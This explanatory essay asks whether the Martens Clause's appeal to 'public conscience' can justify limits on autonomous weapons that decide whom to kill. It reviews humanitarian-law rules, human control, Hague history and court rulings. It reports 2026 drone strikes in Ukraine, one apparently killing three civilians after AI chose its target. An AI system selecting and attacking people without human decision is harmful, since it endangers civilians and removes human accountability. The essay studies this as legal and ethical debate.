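# Can public conscience justify limits on letting AI make grave decisions?

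## What does it mean to base a limit on public conscience?

Since 1899, treaties on the conduct of war have included the Martens Clause, which refers to "the dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty rule covers. Human rights groups and some scholars now invoke it against weapons that choose their own targets. The hardest case for them is a drone that picks out and kills an enemy fighter on a front line who has not surrendered and is not wounded. A soldier in the same place could lawfully have fired the same shot. No civilian is harmed, but no human chose the target or approved the attack.

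Those who appeal to public conscience hold that people at large find it intolerable for a machine to decide that someone will die, even when the law permits the killing, and that this judgement should count. Their objection is to the delegation itself. The usual worry about accountability, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes as concerning a system that "kills wrongly", does not apply to a lawful killing, because nobody has committed a crime to answer for.

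Two attacks reported in 2026 resemble this case, but neither fits it. In June, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a battlefield test two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. The account comes from the industry itself, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) was still adding "if confirmed" in August. Both soldiers may well have been lawful targets. But Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of the drones' attack mode, "we know everything will be dead". A weapon with that instruction produces a lawful result only when no one but enemy fighters happens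 to be nearby.

In the other attack, on 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Ukrainian investigators believe that AI chose the drone's final target. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that experts think these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. People can object to civilian deaths without appealing to public conscience. The invented case is useful because it removes the civilians and the reckless instruction, leaving only the question of who decided.

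### The clause and the law around it

The modern wording of the Martens Clause is in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. In cases not covered by the Protocol or other international agreements, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of principles of international law derived from "established custom", "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Established custom means customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe the law requires it. Lawyers usually read the principles of humanity as requiring humane treatment and respect for life and dignity. Public conscience is a shared moral judgement of some kind, but whether it amounts to more than majority opinion is disputed.

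The clause covers combatants, so the dead fighter is not excluded merely for being a lawful target. But it applies only where other agreements leave a gap, and a defender of the drone can reply that the law already deals with the killing of enemy fighters. Lawyers also disagree about the clause's legal force. As the philosopher Rob Sparrow explained in a 2017 series on the blog of the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross), some read it as little more than a reminder that customary law still applies, while others read it as an independent source of prohibitions.

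The clause belongs to international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars are fought, including whom the parties may attack and with what weapons. Debates about weapons rely mainly on three of its rules. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) locates these rules in Articles 51 and 57 of Protocol I and also cites Article 36, which requires states to review the legality of each new weapon before they use it.

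Many critics think that machines will fail these tests. A paper from GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, reports that they see "insurmountable challenges" in distinction, proportionality and precaution. That objection is serious, but it applies to bad or careless attacks, and the attack by the drone over the front line was neither. None of the three rules explicitly requires a human to make the decision. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and some lawyers infer that these must be people. But a government could argue that the person who planned the mission and launched the drone satisfies the article.

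### Autonomous weapons, human control and outcome parity

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition depends on who performs those two tasks and has little to do with how clever the machine is. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, sorts weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human "in the loop", such as an ordinary pistol, does nothing until a person acts. A weapon with a human "on the loop" does some of the work itself, but a person can always step in. An "out-of-the-loop" weapon selects and engages targets by itself. A sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area belongs in this group, even though a commander can switch it off. *Warfare* also places Israel's Iron Dome there because people cannot monitor and react at anything like its speed.

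Iron Dome intercepts rockets, and few people think a human must decide whether to destroy a rocket. The objection from conscience therefore covers fewer machines than the definition does. It concerns machines that decide whether a person dies. That is the clearest example of a grave decision, meaning one that can end a life or do comparable harm that is hard to reverse. Imposing a long prison sentence is another example. The argument developed around weapons because the Martens Clause is part of the law of war, but the idea of a grave decision also applies outside war.

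Human control means that a person has enough understanding, judgement and power to intervene that they, not the system, make the decision. Pressing a button is not enough. An operator who approves every target the software proposes, with two seconds for each and no way to check, controls very little. Governments and humanitarian bodies word the requirement differently. *Law at the Speed of AI* summarises United States policy as calling for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That wording allows a weapon that finds its own targets, as long as somebody used judgement in launching it. The ICRC's 2026 advocacy paper, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, proposes stricter terms, with limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. On this view control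 comes in degrees, so a commander who sends a drone over one trench for ten minutes has decided much more than one who releases it over a province for a week.

Outcome parity is the assumption that a machine's results are as good and as lawful as a human's. It has to hold across all the situations where an army would use the machine, since one lawful strike may be luck. This parity has not been established, and there are grounds for doubting it. The ICRC observes that promoters of new weapons often promise more humane and precise warfare, but that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation".

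Assuming outcome parity is still useful because it separates objections that are usually raised together. A speaker at the *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) traced the horror of these weapons to three things: the "Machine Mind", which has its own ideas of whom to harm; the "Missing Human", who has no role in the decision; and the "Inadequate Machine", which knows too little to be accurate. Outcome parity removes the objection about inadequacy, but the objection that no human has a role in the decision remains.

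Principled opposition is opposition that would remain even if the machine performed as well as or better than a person. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey, distinguishes it from opposition that depends on expected consequences such as civilian protection, legal compliance or the risk of escalation. The survey measures principled opposition by agreement with statements such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. These statements express the sentiment but do not specify that the machine performs well, so a respondent could agree while picturing a drone that cannot tell a farmer from a soldier.

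### The argument in five steps

Human Rights Watch, in *Heed the Call* (2018), urged states, experts and the general public to examine fully autonomous weapons under the Martens Clause. Reduced to its premises, the argument that campaigners build on the clause goes like this:

1. Shared moral judgement condemns handing decisions about who dies to machines.
2. It is possible to know what that judgement is.
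3. The judgement has legal or moral force, so that states have a reason to heed it.
4. That force holds even when the outcomes are lawful.
5. So a limit on such delegation is justified.

Campaigners tend to go straight from reporting public feeling to concluding that a limit is justified. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper from the Stop Killer Robots coalition of campaign groups, tells governments that "public alarm is growing" directly after a passage on reported harm to civilians from military AI in Iran and Gaza. Alarm at civilian deaths is a moral judgement, and probably a widely shared one, but it is a judgement about an outcome. It doesn't justify a limit on a drone that killed only a fighter. To justify that limit, campaigners would have to show that people also object to letting AI make the decision to kill.

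People who appeal to public conscience would also have to say whose judgement they mean and how they know it. Opinion polls, expert statements and long public debate may give different answers, and some people have had little part in any of them. Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, writes from "a Global South vantage point" and complains that others often discuss voices from the Global South but barely listen to them. If the judgement came from only a few rich countries, it would be an odd basis for a rule that binds everyone.

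The premise about force covers both legal and moral force, which are different. Legal force would have to come through the Martens Clause, so it depends on how lawyers read the clause. Moral force needs some other source. For instance, a judgement that many people share after reflection might be evidence of what is right, or governments might owe respect to their citizens' deepest convictions. Someone could accept either of these views and still think that the clause has no legal effect.

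The hardest claim to defend is that public conscience still has force when the outcome is lawful. The law of war permits much that would shock most people who saw it, such as shelling enemy soldiers while they sleep. If revulsion alone could override the lawfulness of a death, it would threaten that rule and a good part of IHL. A defender of the argument must therefore explain how a machine's decision differs from other lawful acts that people find repugnant.

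An appeal to human dignity can support that premise without relying on what the public thinks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* states the position that delegating kill decisions to machines "violates human dignity regardless of outcomes". If so, it would violate dignity even in a society where nobody minded, and no poll could refute the claim. Instead of finding out what the public believes, anyone who argues this way has to explain why the drone's shot offends the fighter's dignity when a soldier's identical shot would not.

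The two routes are easy to confuse because both use the word "conscience". Owuamanam holds that the decision to end a life "requires a conscience", regardless of arguments about accuracy. This conscience belongs to whoever makes the decision, whereas the Martens Clause refers to the conscience of the public, which judges the practice from outside. A person can accept both ideas and think that the public conscience demands a decision-maker who has a conscience. But what the public thinks and whether killing requires a conscience are separate questions, so a survey that found worldwide disgust at killer robots would not settle the second, philosophical one.

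A limit need not ban everything autonomous, and the ICRC states that this is not its aim. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target humans directly, and restrict the rest, so the drone in the example would be prohibited. Yet the ICRC introduces the prohibited group as weapons with "an unacceptable risk of violating IHL". Outcome parity greatly weakens that reason, so the case against the drone has to rest on the delegation of life-and-death decisions to machines, which the same paper lists separately as an "ethical dilemma".

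### Illegal, wrong, or legitimately forbidden

People can use "unacceptable" to make three separate claims, and those who agree on the word may disagree about all three.

Basing a limit on public conscience may mean claiming that delegating the decision to kill is already illegal. If this is true, the state that launched the drone broke the law even without a new treaty, and it should have rejected the weapon in its own Article 36 review. Public conscience can support this claim only through existing law, in practice the Martens Clause.

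Basing a limit on public conscience may mean claiming that it is morally wrong to let AI make grave decisions. A person can believe this and still accept that the law permits it, just as someone can think a war is unjust but that every shot fired in it is lawful. On this reading, public conscience is at most evidence that the delegation is wrong, because a majority can be mistaken about right and wrong.

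Or it may mean that a new law against the practice would be legitimate, in that states would be entitled to make one and would have good enough reasons to do so. This claim doesn't depend on either of the others. The ICRC points to the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before the use of such weapons became widespread. States may forbid a weapon because it would be hard to control once it had spread, even if some uses of it would be harmless. Nor is the wrongness of a practice enough to justify a law against it, since many wrongs are legal, such as breaking most promises. Public conscience probably supports this claim more easily than the others, because what people want after reflection is an ordinary reason for making law, although it must still be weighed against other reasons.

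The diplomatic dispute is mostly about whether to make new law. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva to review it. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a majority of participating governments thought the existing laws of war unsuited to automated targeting. Russia contended that those laws already govern autonomous weapons, so an autonomous attack could still be illegal under them. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

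Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. This is good evidence that many governments would regard a new law as legitimate, but weak evidence that the practice is already illegal. It may even be slight evidence against that, since states seldom work so hard to prohibit something they are sure is already prohibited. The ICRC replies that IHL already restricts these weapons but "does not provide all the answers", and that a treaty would add clarity. The failure to agree is also weak evidence that public conscience is silent or divided, because the convention works by consensus and any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

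## What legal force does the Martens Clause have?

The claim that existing law already forbids machines from deciding who dies depends on whether the Martens Clause can prohibit anything by itself or is only a reminder of states' other obligations. Courts have cited the clause respectfully for decades, but a court can praise a principle and decide the case on other grounds. The useful test is whether each judgment would have come out differently without the clause.

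### The dispute at The Hague

Delegates met at The Hague in 1899 to write down the rules of war on land, but they could not agree on how to treat civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. According to Rupert Ticehurst's *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (1997), the large military powers wanted to treat them as *francs-tireurs*, irregular fighters whom the occupier could execute. Smaller states, which had more reason to expect an occupation, argued that these civilians were lawful combatants.

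One of the Russian delegates was Fyodor Martens, a jurist whom contemporaries called the "Soul of the Hague Peace Conference", according to *Feodor Martens, Architect of the Hague Tradition of International Law*. Martens read out a declaration, and the conference worked it into the preamble of its convention on land war. In the preamble, the delegates concede that they could not agree on rules for every circumstance, and add that they do not mean to leave unforeseen cases to the "arbitrary judgment" of military commanders. The clause follows in much the same terms as the modern version, but it was meant to apply only until states issued a more complete code.

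The smaller states did not get an article protecting civilians who resist an occupation. Even so, Auguste Beernaert, the senior Belgian delegate, announced that because of the declaration he could now vote for two draft articles he had objected to.

Lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions from that vote. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen reasoned in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) that a mere promise to keep applying customary law could not have won Beernaert over, because custom would have applied anyway. He concluded that Beernaert must have thought the declaration added some protection of its own, and noted that no other delegate contradicted Beernaert. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese argued in a 2000 article that the clause was a diplomatic device. Martens needed to break the deadlock between the great powers and the small ones, and found a formula loose enough for both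 sides to accept without giving up their positions. If Cassese is right, the vote shows only that the device worked, and Beernaert may have supported the clause whatever he thought of its legal effect.

Cassese's explanation fits the outcome better, since the clause left the dispute unresolved. But his explanation doesn't settle what the clause means now. Many treaty provisions began as ways out of a deadlock, and states later repeated this one in treaties where it wasn't needed to placate Belgium.

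### From preamble to article

A second Hague convention on land war repeated the clause in 1907. All four Geneva Conventions of 1949 then included it, but for a narrower purpose. Distefano and Henry, in *Final Provisions, Including the Martens Clause (1949 Geneva Conventions)*, note that the drafters introduced it in connection with denunciation, the formal act by which a state withdraws from a treaty. A state that leaves the Conventions is still bound by the principles of international law that existed alongside them. Here the clause does look like a reminder of those principles, and Shahabuddeen more or less concedes this for the 1949 version while denying it for the usual one.

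The Protocols of 1977 brought back the general version. The 1973 draft of Protocol I had the clause in its preamble, but the diplomatic conference moved it to the first article. Ticehurst thinks states did this to stress its importance. That is plausible, because an article can impose obligations, while a preamble mainly helps lawyers interpret a treaty. Protocol II, on civil wars, kept the clause in the preamble, where it mentions humanity and public conscience but not custom. The clause is also in the preamble to the 1980 convention on conventional weapons, whose parties were arguing about autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026.

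American, British and German military manuals also refer to the clause, as Theodor Meron (2000) shows in *The Martens Clause, Principles of Humanity, and Dictates of Public Conscience*. But endorsing the clause, even for a century, doesn't mean that states agree on what it requires. The ICRC's large 2005 study of customary humanitarian law left the clause out as not "developed in sufficient detail".

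### Five readings and what a court could do with each

Suppose an army acquires a device that permanently deafens enemy soldiers. No treaty mentions such a device, and a court has to decide whether the army may use it.

If the clause is a reminder that custom still applies, the court looks for a customary rule to apply, such as the rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. If no customary rule condemns the device, the clause adds nothing. Meron notes that the United States reads the clause roughly this way. In its view, old customary rules survive a new treaty unless the treaty alters them, and custom can still produce new ones. Ticehurst associates the reminder reading with Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer.

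A more generous reading treats the clause as an aid to interpretation. The rule against unnecessary suffering is vague, and reasonable people could disagree about whether lifelong deafness is "unnecessary" when the alternative is being shot. On this view, a judge should resolve the doubt by asking what humanity and public conscience require. In *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause* (2025), a post on Articles of War, the blog of West Point's Lieber Institute, Paulina Rob names Cassese and Meron among those who have discussed the clause as an interpretive tool. Used this way, the clause can help a judge decide what an unclear rule means, but it can't supply a missing rule.

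Some lawyers would use the clause to change how courts identify custom. A customary rule normally requires both a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires that practice. A new weapon leaves hardly any practice to examine, because most states do not own it and those that do may not have fought a war since acquiring it. If the clause lowers the amount of practice required, a court could infer a customary ban on the deafening device from widespread and serious statements by states that its use is unacceptable. Cassese also defended this version, but only for humanitarian law. States still make the law on this reading, but courts give more weight than usual to what states say they are obliged to do and less to what they have done.

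Alternatively, the clause may bar a court from treating the law's silence as permission. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice reasoned that restrictions on states cannot be presumed, and governments have since relied on the case to argue that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. Rob describes the opposing use of the Martens Clause as a "reverse Lotus principle". Similarly, under the German military manual that Meron cites, an act of war is not necessarily permissible just because no rule expressly prohibits it. On this reading, the army with the deafening device could not win just by showing that nobody had banned it.

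It is less clear what the judge should do next. A court that has found neither a prohibition nor a permission needs another basis for its decision. Rob, citing the legal scholar Michael Salter, observes that this pushes the argument towards the broader readings.

On the broadest reading, humanity and public conscience are an independent source of law, alongside treaties and custom. A court could then prohibit the device even if no state had ever accepted a rule against it. Shahabuddeen is the best-known judicial defender of this view. Salter's account, as Rob presents it, comes close to it in describing humanity and conscience as abstract principles from which a court could derive an open-ended number of specific rules.

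Ticehurst makes the political case for going this far. International law has no legislature, so moral standards take a long time to become rules, and new weapons arrive faster than treaties. States that own a weapon can also refuse to sign a treaty against it and object whenever a customary rule begins to form. The United States told the International Court of Justice that custom on nuclear weapons could not arise over the objection of the nuclear states, whose interests it would affect most. If so, the states that most need restraining can veto the restraint. Ticehurst sees the clause as a way around that veto because it ties the law of war to a moral code that does not depend on the consent of powerful states.

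Ticehurst relies mainly on the public conscience. He thinks the principles of humanity add little to the existing rule that an army may use no more force than it needs for a legitimate military aim. That makes his position vulnerable to Greenwood's objection that "the public conscience" is too vague to serve as a separate rule of law. It also creates a practical problem that Ticehurst does not dwell on. A government that never accepted a prohibition has less reason than usual to obey it when it sees that judges derived the prohibition from other people's moral views.

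### *Krupp*

The strongest judicial language in favour of the clause comes from an American military tribunal at Nuremberg. In 1948 it convicted Alfried Krupp and other managers of his steel and arms firm of crimes including plunder in occupied countries and exploiting forced labour. In a passage Shahabuddeen quotes, the tribunal called the preamble of the 1907 convention "much more than a pious declaration". It said the clause makes established usage, humanity and public conscience "the legal yardstick" for cases that the specific provisions do not cover.

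Taken alone, that sentence supports the independent-source reading, since it gives judges a yardstick for cases the written rules do not cover. But the written rules did cover plunder. The regulations annexed to the same convention forbid pillage and the confiscation of private property in occupied territory, and the tribunal could convict on those articles. It also named all the standards together, so it did not have to say what public conscience would have required without established usage. *Krupp* shows that judges took the clause seriously as law soon after the Second World War, but the convictions for plunder would almost certainly have stood without it.

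### The *Nuclear Weapons* opinion

The biggest test of the clause came when the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. No treaty banned them outright at the time, and few weapons are more likely to shock the public conscience.

The nuclear powers argued for a narrow reading of the Martens Clause. The United Kingdom (1995) told the Court that no binding instrument specifically prohibits nuclear weapons in all circumstances, so the lawfulness of using one depends on the facts of each case. Ticehurst reports that Britain accepted that the lack of a treaty ban does not by itself prove that a weapon can be used lawfully. But Britain argued that the clause does not make the weapon illegal either, so an opponent has to point to a prohibition in customary law, and if there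 is none, the state's conduct must be permissible.

The Russian Federation (1995) started from the principle that a state may do anything international law does not prohibit, and dismissed the clause as a "blanket formula". According to Ticehurst, it also argued that the clause had expired. The 1899 text was to apply "until a more complete code" existed, and Russia thought that the treaties of 1949 and 1977 had supplied one. The wording gives this argument some support, but those same treaties restate the clause, which states would be unlikely to do if the treaties had made it unnecessary.

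The International Court of Justice (1996) rejected the Russian argument, saying that the clause's continuing existence and applicability were "not to be doubted". It held that the clause is customary law, so it also binds states that never joined Protocol I. The court called the clause an effective means of dealing with the rapid evolution of military technology. It also cited the clause as confirmation that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons, although most of that law predates them.

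The Court used the clause to support the last of these points, but nobody in the case disputed it, and the Court had already reached the same conclusion on other grounds. It reasoned that humanitarian law by its nature applies to all forms of warfare and all kinds of weapons, including future ones. Britain, Russia and the United States had all accepted that the law of armed conflict covers nuclear weapons. Even International Court of Justice Vice-President Stephen Schwebel, whose dissent went on to stress some fifty years of nuclear deployment, agreed that the clause implies that old principles govern newly invented weapons.

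The Court did not rely on the Martens Clause when it considered whether custom banned the use of nuclear weapons, although the clause might have changed the answer. It looked for a ban in the ordinary way and did not find one. States were "profoundly divided" over whether fifty years without nuclear use reflected a legal duty or just the absence of an occasion. Many General Assembly resolutions had called the use of nuclear weapons illegal, but several had passed with substantial numbers of votes against and abstentions, and the Court thought they fell short of proving the necessary *opinio juris*. It saw a legal conviction starting to form but held back by the continuing practice of deterrence. The Court had an obvious opportunity here to say that the Martens Clause relaxes the requirement of state practice, and it did not.

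The Court then applied the general rules of humanitarian law. It found nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the requirements to distinguish civilians from military targets and to spare combatants unnecessary suffering. By seven votes to seven, with the President's casting vote, it advised that their use would generally be unlawful, but that it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. Both parts of that answer rest on rules other than the Martens Clause, so the Court could have written much the same opinion if the clause had never been adopted in 1899.

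### Shahabuddeen's dissent

Shahabuddeen thought the Court could and should have given a definite answer, and the clause was one of his main reasons. He argued that the clause is a source of law, starting from the Court's own finding that it is a customary rule. A rule has to set some standard of conduct, and he could not see what standard the clause sets if it only points to rules that exist elsewhere. Reading it as just a reminder of those rules therefore seemed to him to deny the rule while claiming to apply it.

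Shahabuddeen also relied on the Clause's wording. Under it, people "remain" under the protection of the principles, which implies that the principles already have force. The 1977 version lists established custom, humanity and public conscience side by side. Since custom can produce law on its own, he thought it improbable that the drafters meant to require all three together. He concluded that humanity and conscience must each be able to produce law too.

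These arguments are good but not conclusive. Rob's discussion in Articles of War suggests an answer to the first. On every reading she considers, she classes the clause as what lawyers call a secondary norm, a rule about how to find, interpret or create other rules. A rule that tells judges to read vague provisions humanely has real effects, even though it does not itself prohibit any weapon. So the clause could be more than an empty reminder without being an independent source of law. As for the wording, the text keeps people under "the principles of international law", but the two sides dispute whether public conscience can create such a principle without the agreement of states. The list of three may also be loose drafting, which would be unsurprising if Cassese is right about where the clause came from.

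Shahabuddeen anticipated the complaint that he was letting judges turn public opinion into law. He replied that states had already made the law when they adopted the clause. The Court would only be applying a standard, as courts do when a rule requires reasonable care. It would treat the views of states as evidence of what public conscience requires, and would not ask whether states had consented to a ban.

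The majority discounted General Assembly resolutions because too many states had voted against them or abstained. Shahabuddeen thought a resolution could be good evidence of what the international community finds unacceptable even if it was not unanimous. He cited a 1983 resolution that condemned nuclear war as contrary to "human conscience and reason", and concluded that the Court could find nuclear weapons unacceptable to the public conscience in all circumstances.

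Shahabuddeen's opinion is the most thorough judicial defence of the independent-source reading, but it is a dissent. It also does not show that conscience alone could make a weapon unlawful, because he thought that the Court could also find nuclear weapons in breach of the rule against unnecessary suffering. The idea has kept some support among judges. In a later case on nuclear disarmament, the *Dissenting opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* devoted a section to the clause as an expression of what the judge called the *raison d'humanité*.

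### *Kupreškić*

The fullest use of the clause by a court majority came in a trial unrelated to new weapons. In January 2000, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY (2000), gave judgment on Bosnian Croats accused over the 1993 attack on Ahmići, a village in central Bosnia where the attackers killed Muslim civilians. Cassese presided.

The judges expressly refused to treat humanity and public conscience as independent sources of law, because state practice did not support doing so. They held that the clause requires courts, "as a minimum", to refer to those standards whenever a rule of humanitarian law is not precise enough. They applied this to the duty to take precautions in attack, which leaves commanders much discretion, and said that courts should read that discretion as narrowly as possible and the protection of civilians broadly.

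Their example was a series of attacks on military targets, each causing some incidental damage to civilians. Each attack might be of uncertain legality on its own, but together they might endanger civilians so much that the pattern is unlawful. The example shows how the clause could make a legal difference, but it was hypothetical, because the defendants were on trial for an assault on villagers.

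The tribunal went further on reprisals. A reprisal is a normally illegal act that one side commits to make the other stop breaking the law. Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians in combat zones, but several important states had not ratified it, so the judges asked whether custom forbids them too. They admitted that there was no consistent body of recent state practice. But they said that, because of the Martens Clause, a rule can still emerge under the pressure of humanity or public conscience when practice is "scant or inconsistent". The decisive element may then be *opinio necessitatis*, a shared conviction that the rule is necessary.

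They found that conviction in an American army manual of 1956, a Dutch soldiers' handbook of 1974, a General Assembly resolution of 1970, and the large number of states that had ratified the Protocol. They noted that governments had rarely claimed a right to such reprisals in the wars of the previous fifty years. But a British manual of 1958 allowed reprisals against civilians who were not in the hands of the enemy, France voted against the ban in 1974 as contrary to existing law, and Britain entered a reservation about reprisals when it ratified the Protocol in 1998. The judges concluded that the customary rule binds even the few states that had wanted to keep such reprisals as an option.

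*Judicial Lawmaking, Discourse Theory, ICTY on Belligerent Reprisals* argues that in this passage the tribunal was justifying a rule rather than identifying an existing one. Much of the reasoning does read that way. The judges wrote that reprisals are barbarous, that they harm people who did nothing wrong, and that war crimes trials now offer a better way to enforce the law. These are excellent reasons for states to adopt the rule, but not evidence that they had done so. The survey of manuals and votes is such evidence, though it would look thin under the test the International Court of Justice had applied four years earlier.

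The two courts may be easier to reconcile than they seem. Hardly any state was carrying out reprisals against civilians and defending them as lawful, whereas the nuclear powers were openly maintaining their arsenals and the doctrine of deterrence. Requiring less state practice can help establish a rule when practice is sparse, but it helps much less when powerful states have a settled practice against the rule.

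The tribunal did not need the customary rule. It noted that Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina had both ratified the Protocols by 1993, so the treaty ban on reprisals applied regardless of custom. The passage is also weaker as independent authority because Cassese defended the same two uses of the clause, as an aid to interpretation and as a reason to require less state practice, in his own article that year.

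### Which readings the courts support

The case law firmly supports the claim that the clause is binding law and that custom still applies where treaties are silent. Even the governments that read the clause most narrowly accepted the point about custom. There is also respectable support for using the clause to interpret vague rules, since the *Kupreškić* judges explicitly adopted that approach and it fits the weight the International Court of Justice gave to humanity in the *Nuclear Weapons* opinion.

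Essentially one judgment supports the view that the clause lowers the demand for state practice, in a passage that did not affect the outcome, and the *Nuclear Weapons* opinion fits poorly with it. No court in these cases relied on the clause to stop a state from inferring that an act is permitted because the law is silent on it. The language of *Krupp* and the dissents supports reading the clause as an independent source of law, but *Kupreškić* explicitly rejects that reading.

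None of these courts prohibited a weapon on public conscience alone, and no other court is known to have done so. The Tokyo District Court came closest to condemning one on broad humanitarian grounds in the *Shimoda* case of 1963, when it held that dropping the atomic bombs was contrary to the laws of war. But in the passage that Shahabuddeen quotes, it relied on the principle that combatants must not cause unnecessary pain, which states had long accepted. The specific bans that the International Court of Justice listed in 1996 all came from instruments that states had negotiated. They covered small explosive projectiles, dum-dum bullets, poison gas and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect.

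## Is the clause too vague to rule out autonomous weapons?

Some campaigners say that the Martens Clause rules out autonomous weapons, but no court has yet used it for this purpose. *Heed the Call*, by Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, makes the most detailed case for their view. Critics can answer that existing law already covers these weapons, so the clause adds nothing, or that "public conscience" is too vague to prohibit anything.

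### The case in *Heed the Call*

Human Rights Watch starts from the clause's opening words, "in cases not covered". International humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all weapons, but "only in general terms". No treaty has rules specific to them, and the drafters of the Geneva Conventions could not have foreseen a machine that decides when to use force. Human Rights Watch concludes that the clause applies, and tests the weapons against both of the clause's moral standards.

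It reads the principles of humanity as a duty to treat people humanely and a duty to respect their lives and dignity. Humane treatment takes compassion, which gives a soldier a reason to capture an enemy instead of killing him, and judgement about when that is possible. A machine feels no compassion. As for judgement, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey reviewed attempts to program ethics into robots and found that they worked only in constrained environments. Respect for life also draws on people's reluctance to kill. A former US Army Ranger who studied this reluctance thought it so strong that many soldiers die before they overcome it. A machine also cannot grasp what a life is worth, so on this view it demeans the people it kills, however accurate it is.

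Except for the point about dignity, this is mostly a prediction about how the weapons will perform. *Heed the Call* describes weapons that follow "pre-programmed algorithms", which poorly describes AI that learns from data. A machine that recognised surrender more reliably than a frightened conscript might treat enemies more humanely without feeling anything. The point about reluctance is stronger, because a soldier might decide not to shoot the fighter on the front line even when the law allowed it, whereas the drone would shoot.

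The public conscience case against autonomous weapons relies on opinion polls, expert statements and government positions. By July 2018, 26 states supported a ban, and almost every state that spoke at the Geneva talks that April had stressed the need for human control. Human Rights Watch treats support for "meaningful human control" as support for banning weapons that lack it. This is hasty, because some governments would count a commander's decision to launch as control.

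Human Rights Watch writes that the weapons would contravene the clause, but it does not choose between the competing readings. It claims only that humanity and conscience are, "at a minimum", factors that states must consider. That claim supports its request for a new treaty but does not make the weapons illegal today, so someone could accept the whole argument and still think that launching the drone is lawful until states agree otherwise.

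The two organisations have since widened the argument. Human Rights Watch (2024) repeated that the weapons would contravene the clause, but the report it published with the Harvard clinic in 2025 concentrates on human rights law. In the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the lead author, Bonnie Docherty, warns that police and border forces will use the weapons too. The news site Common Dreams quotes the report's claim that the weapons are incompatible with the right to peaceful assembly. This part of the argument depends little on the Martens Clause, because human rights law allows the police to use force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. A machine that fired on protesters could therefore be unlawful whatever the public thought of it.

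Their demands have changed as well. In 2018 they rejected any regulation that would let fully autonomous weapons exist. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* combines prohibitions with a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch accepts a text by government experts as a sufficient basis for negotiating, although it thinks the text leaves out some of the progress made. The main reason given in its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) is that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed", a reason that does not apply to the drone that kills only a fighter.

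### Does existing law leave a gap?

Some governments say existing international humanitarian law is enough to deal with autonomous weapons. The ICRC disagrees, but it supplies much of the evidence for their view. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls the existing rules "technology neutral" and finds that they already prohibit some autonomous weapons altogether. It leaves the Martens Clause outside its scope but still derives strict limits from other rules. For example, a commander must make sure in advance that every strike the weapon could make, wherever and whenever it is active, would be lawful. This raises the question of what the clause adds.

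The answer depends on what "not covered" means. It could mean that no treaty mentions the weapon. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2023) came close to this meaning in its notes for a draft resolution, which restate the clause for cases "not covered by specific IHL treaties". Most autonomous weapons are not covered in this sense, though landmines, which the ICRC counts as rudimentary autonomous weapons, have their own treaties. But no treaty mentions most rifles or armoured trucks either. A lawyer could therefore raise the clause against almost any weapon, and the lack of a treaty doesn't indicate whether the weapon is objectionable.

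At the other extreme, a case might count as uncovered only if no rule of IHL applies to it. No weapon could meet that condition, because distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every attack. Opponents need this reading to dismiss the clause at the outset, but it is hard to reconcile with the *Nuclear Weapons* opinion, in which the International Court of Justice applied the general rules to every weapon and still saw a use for the clause.

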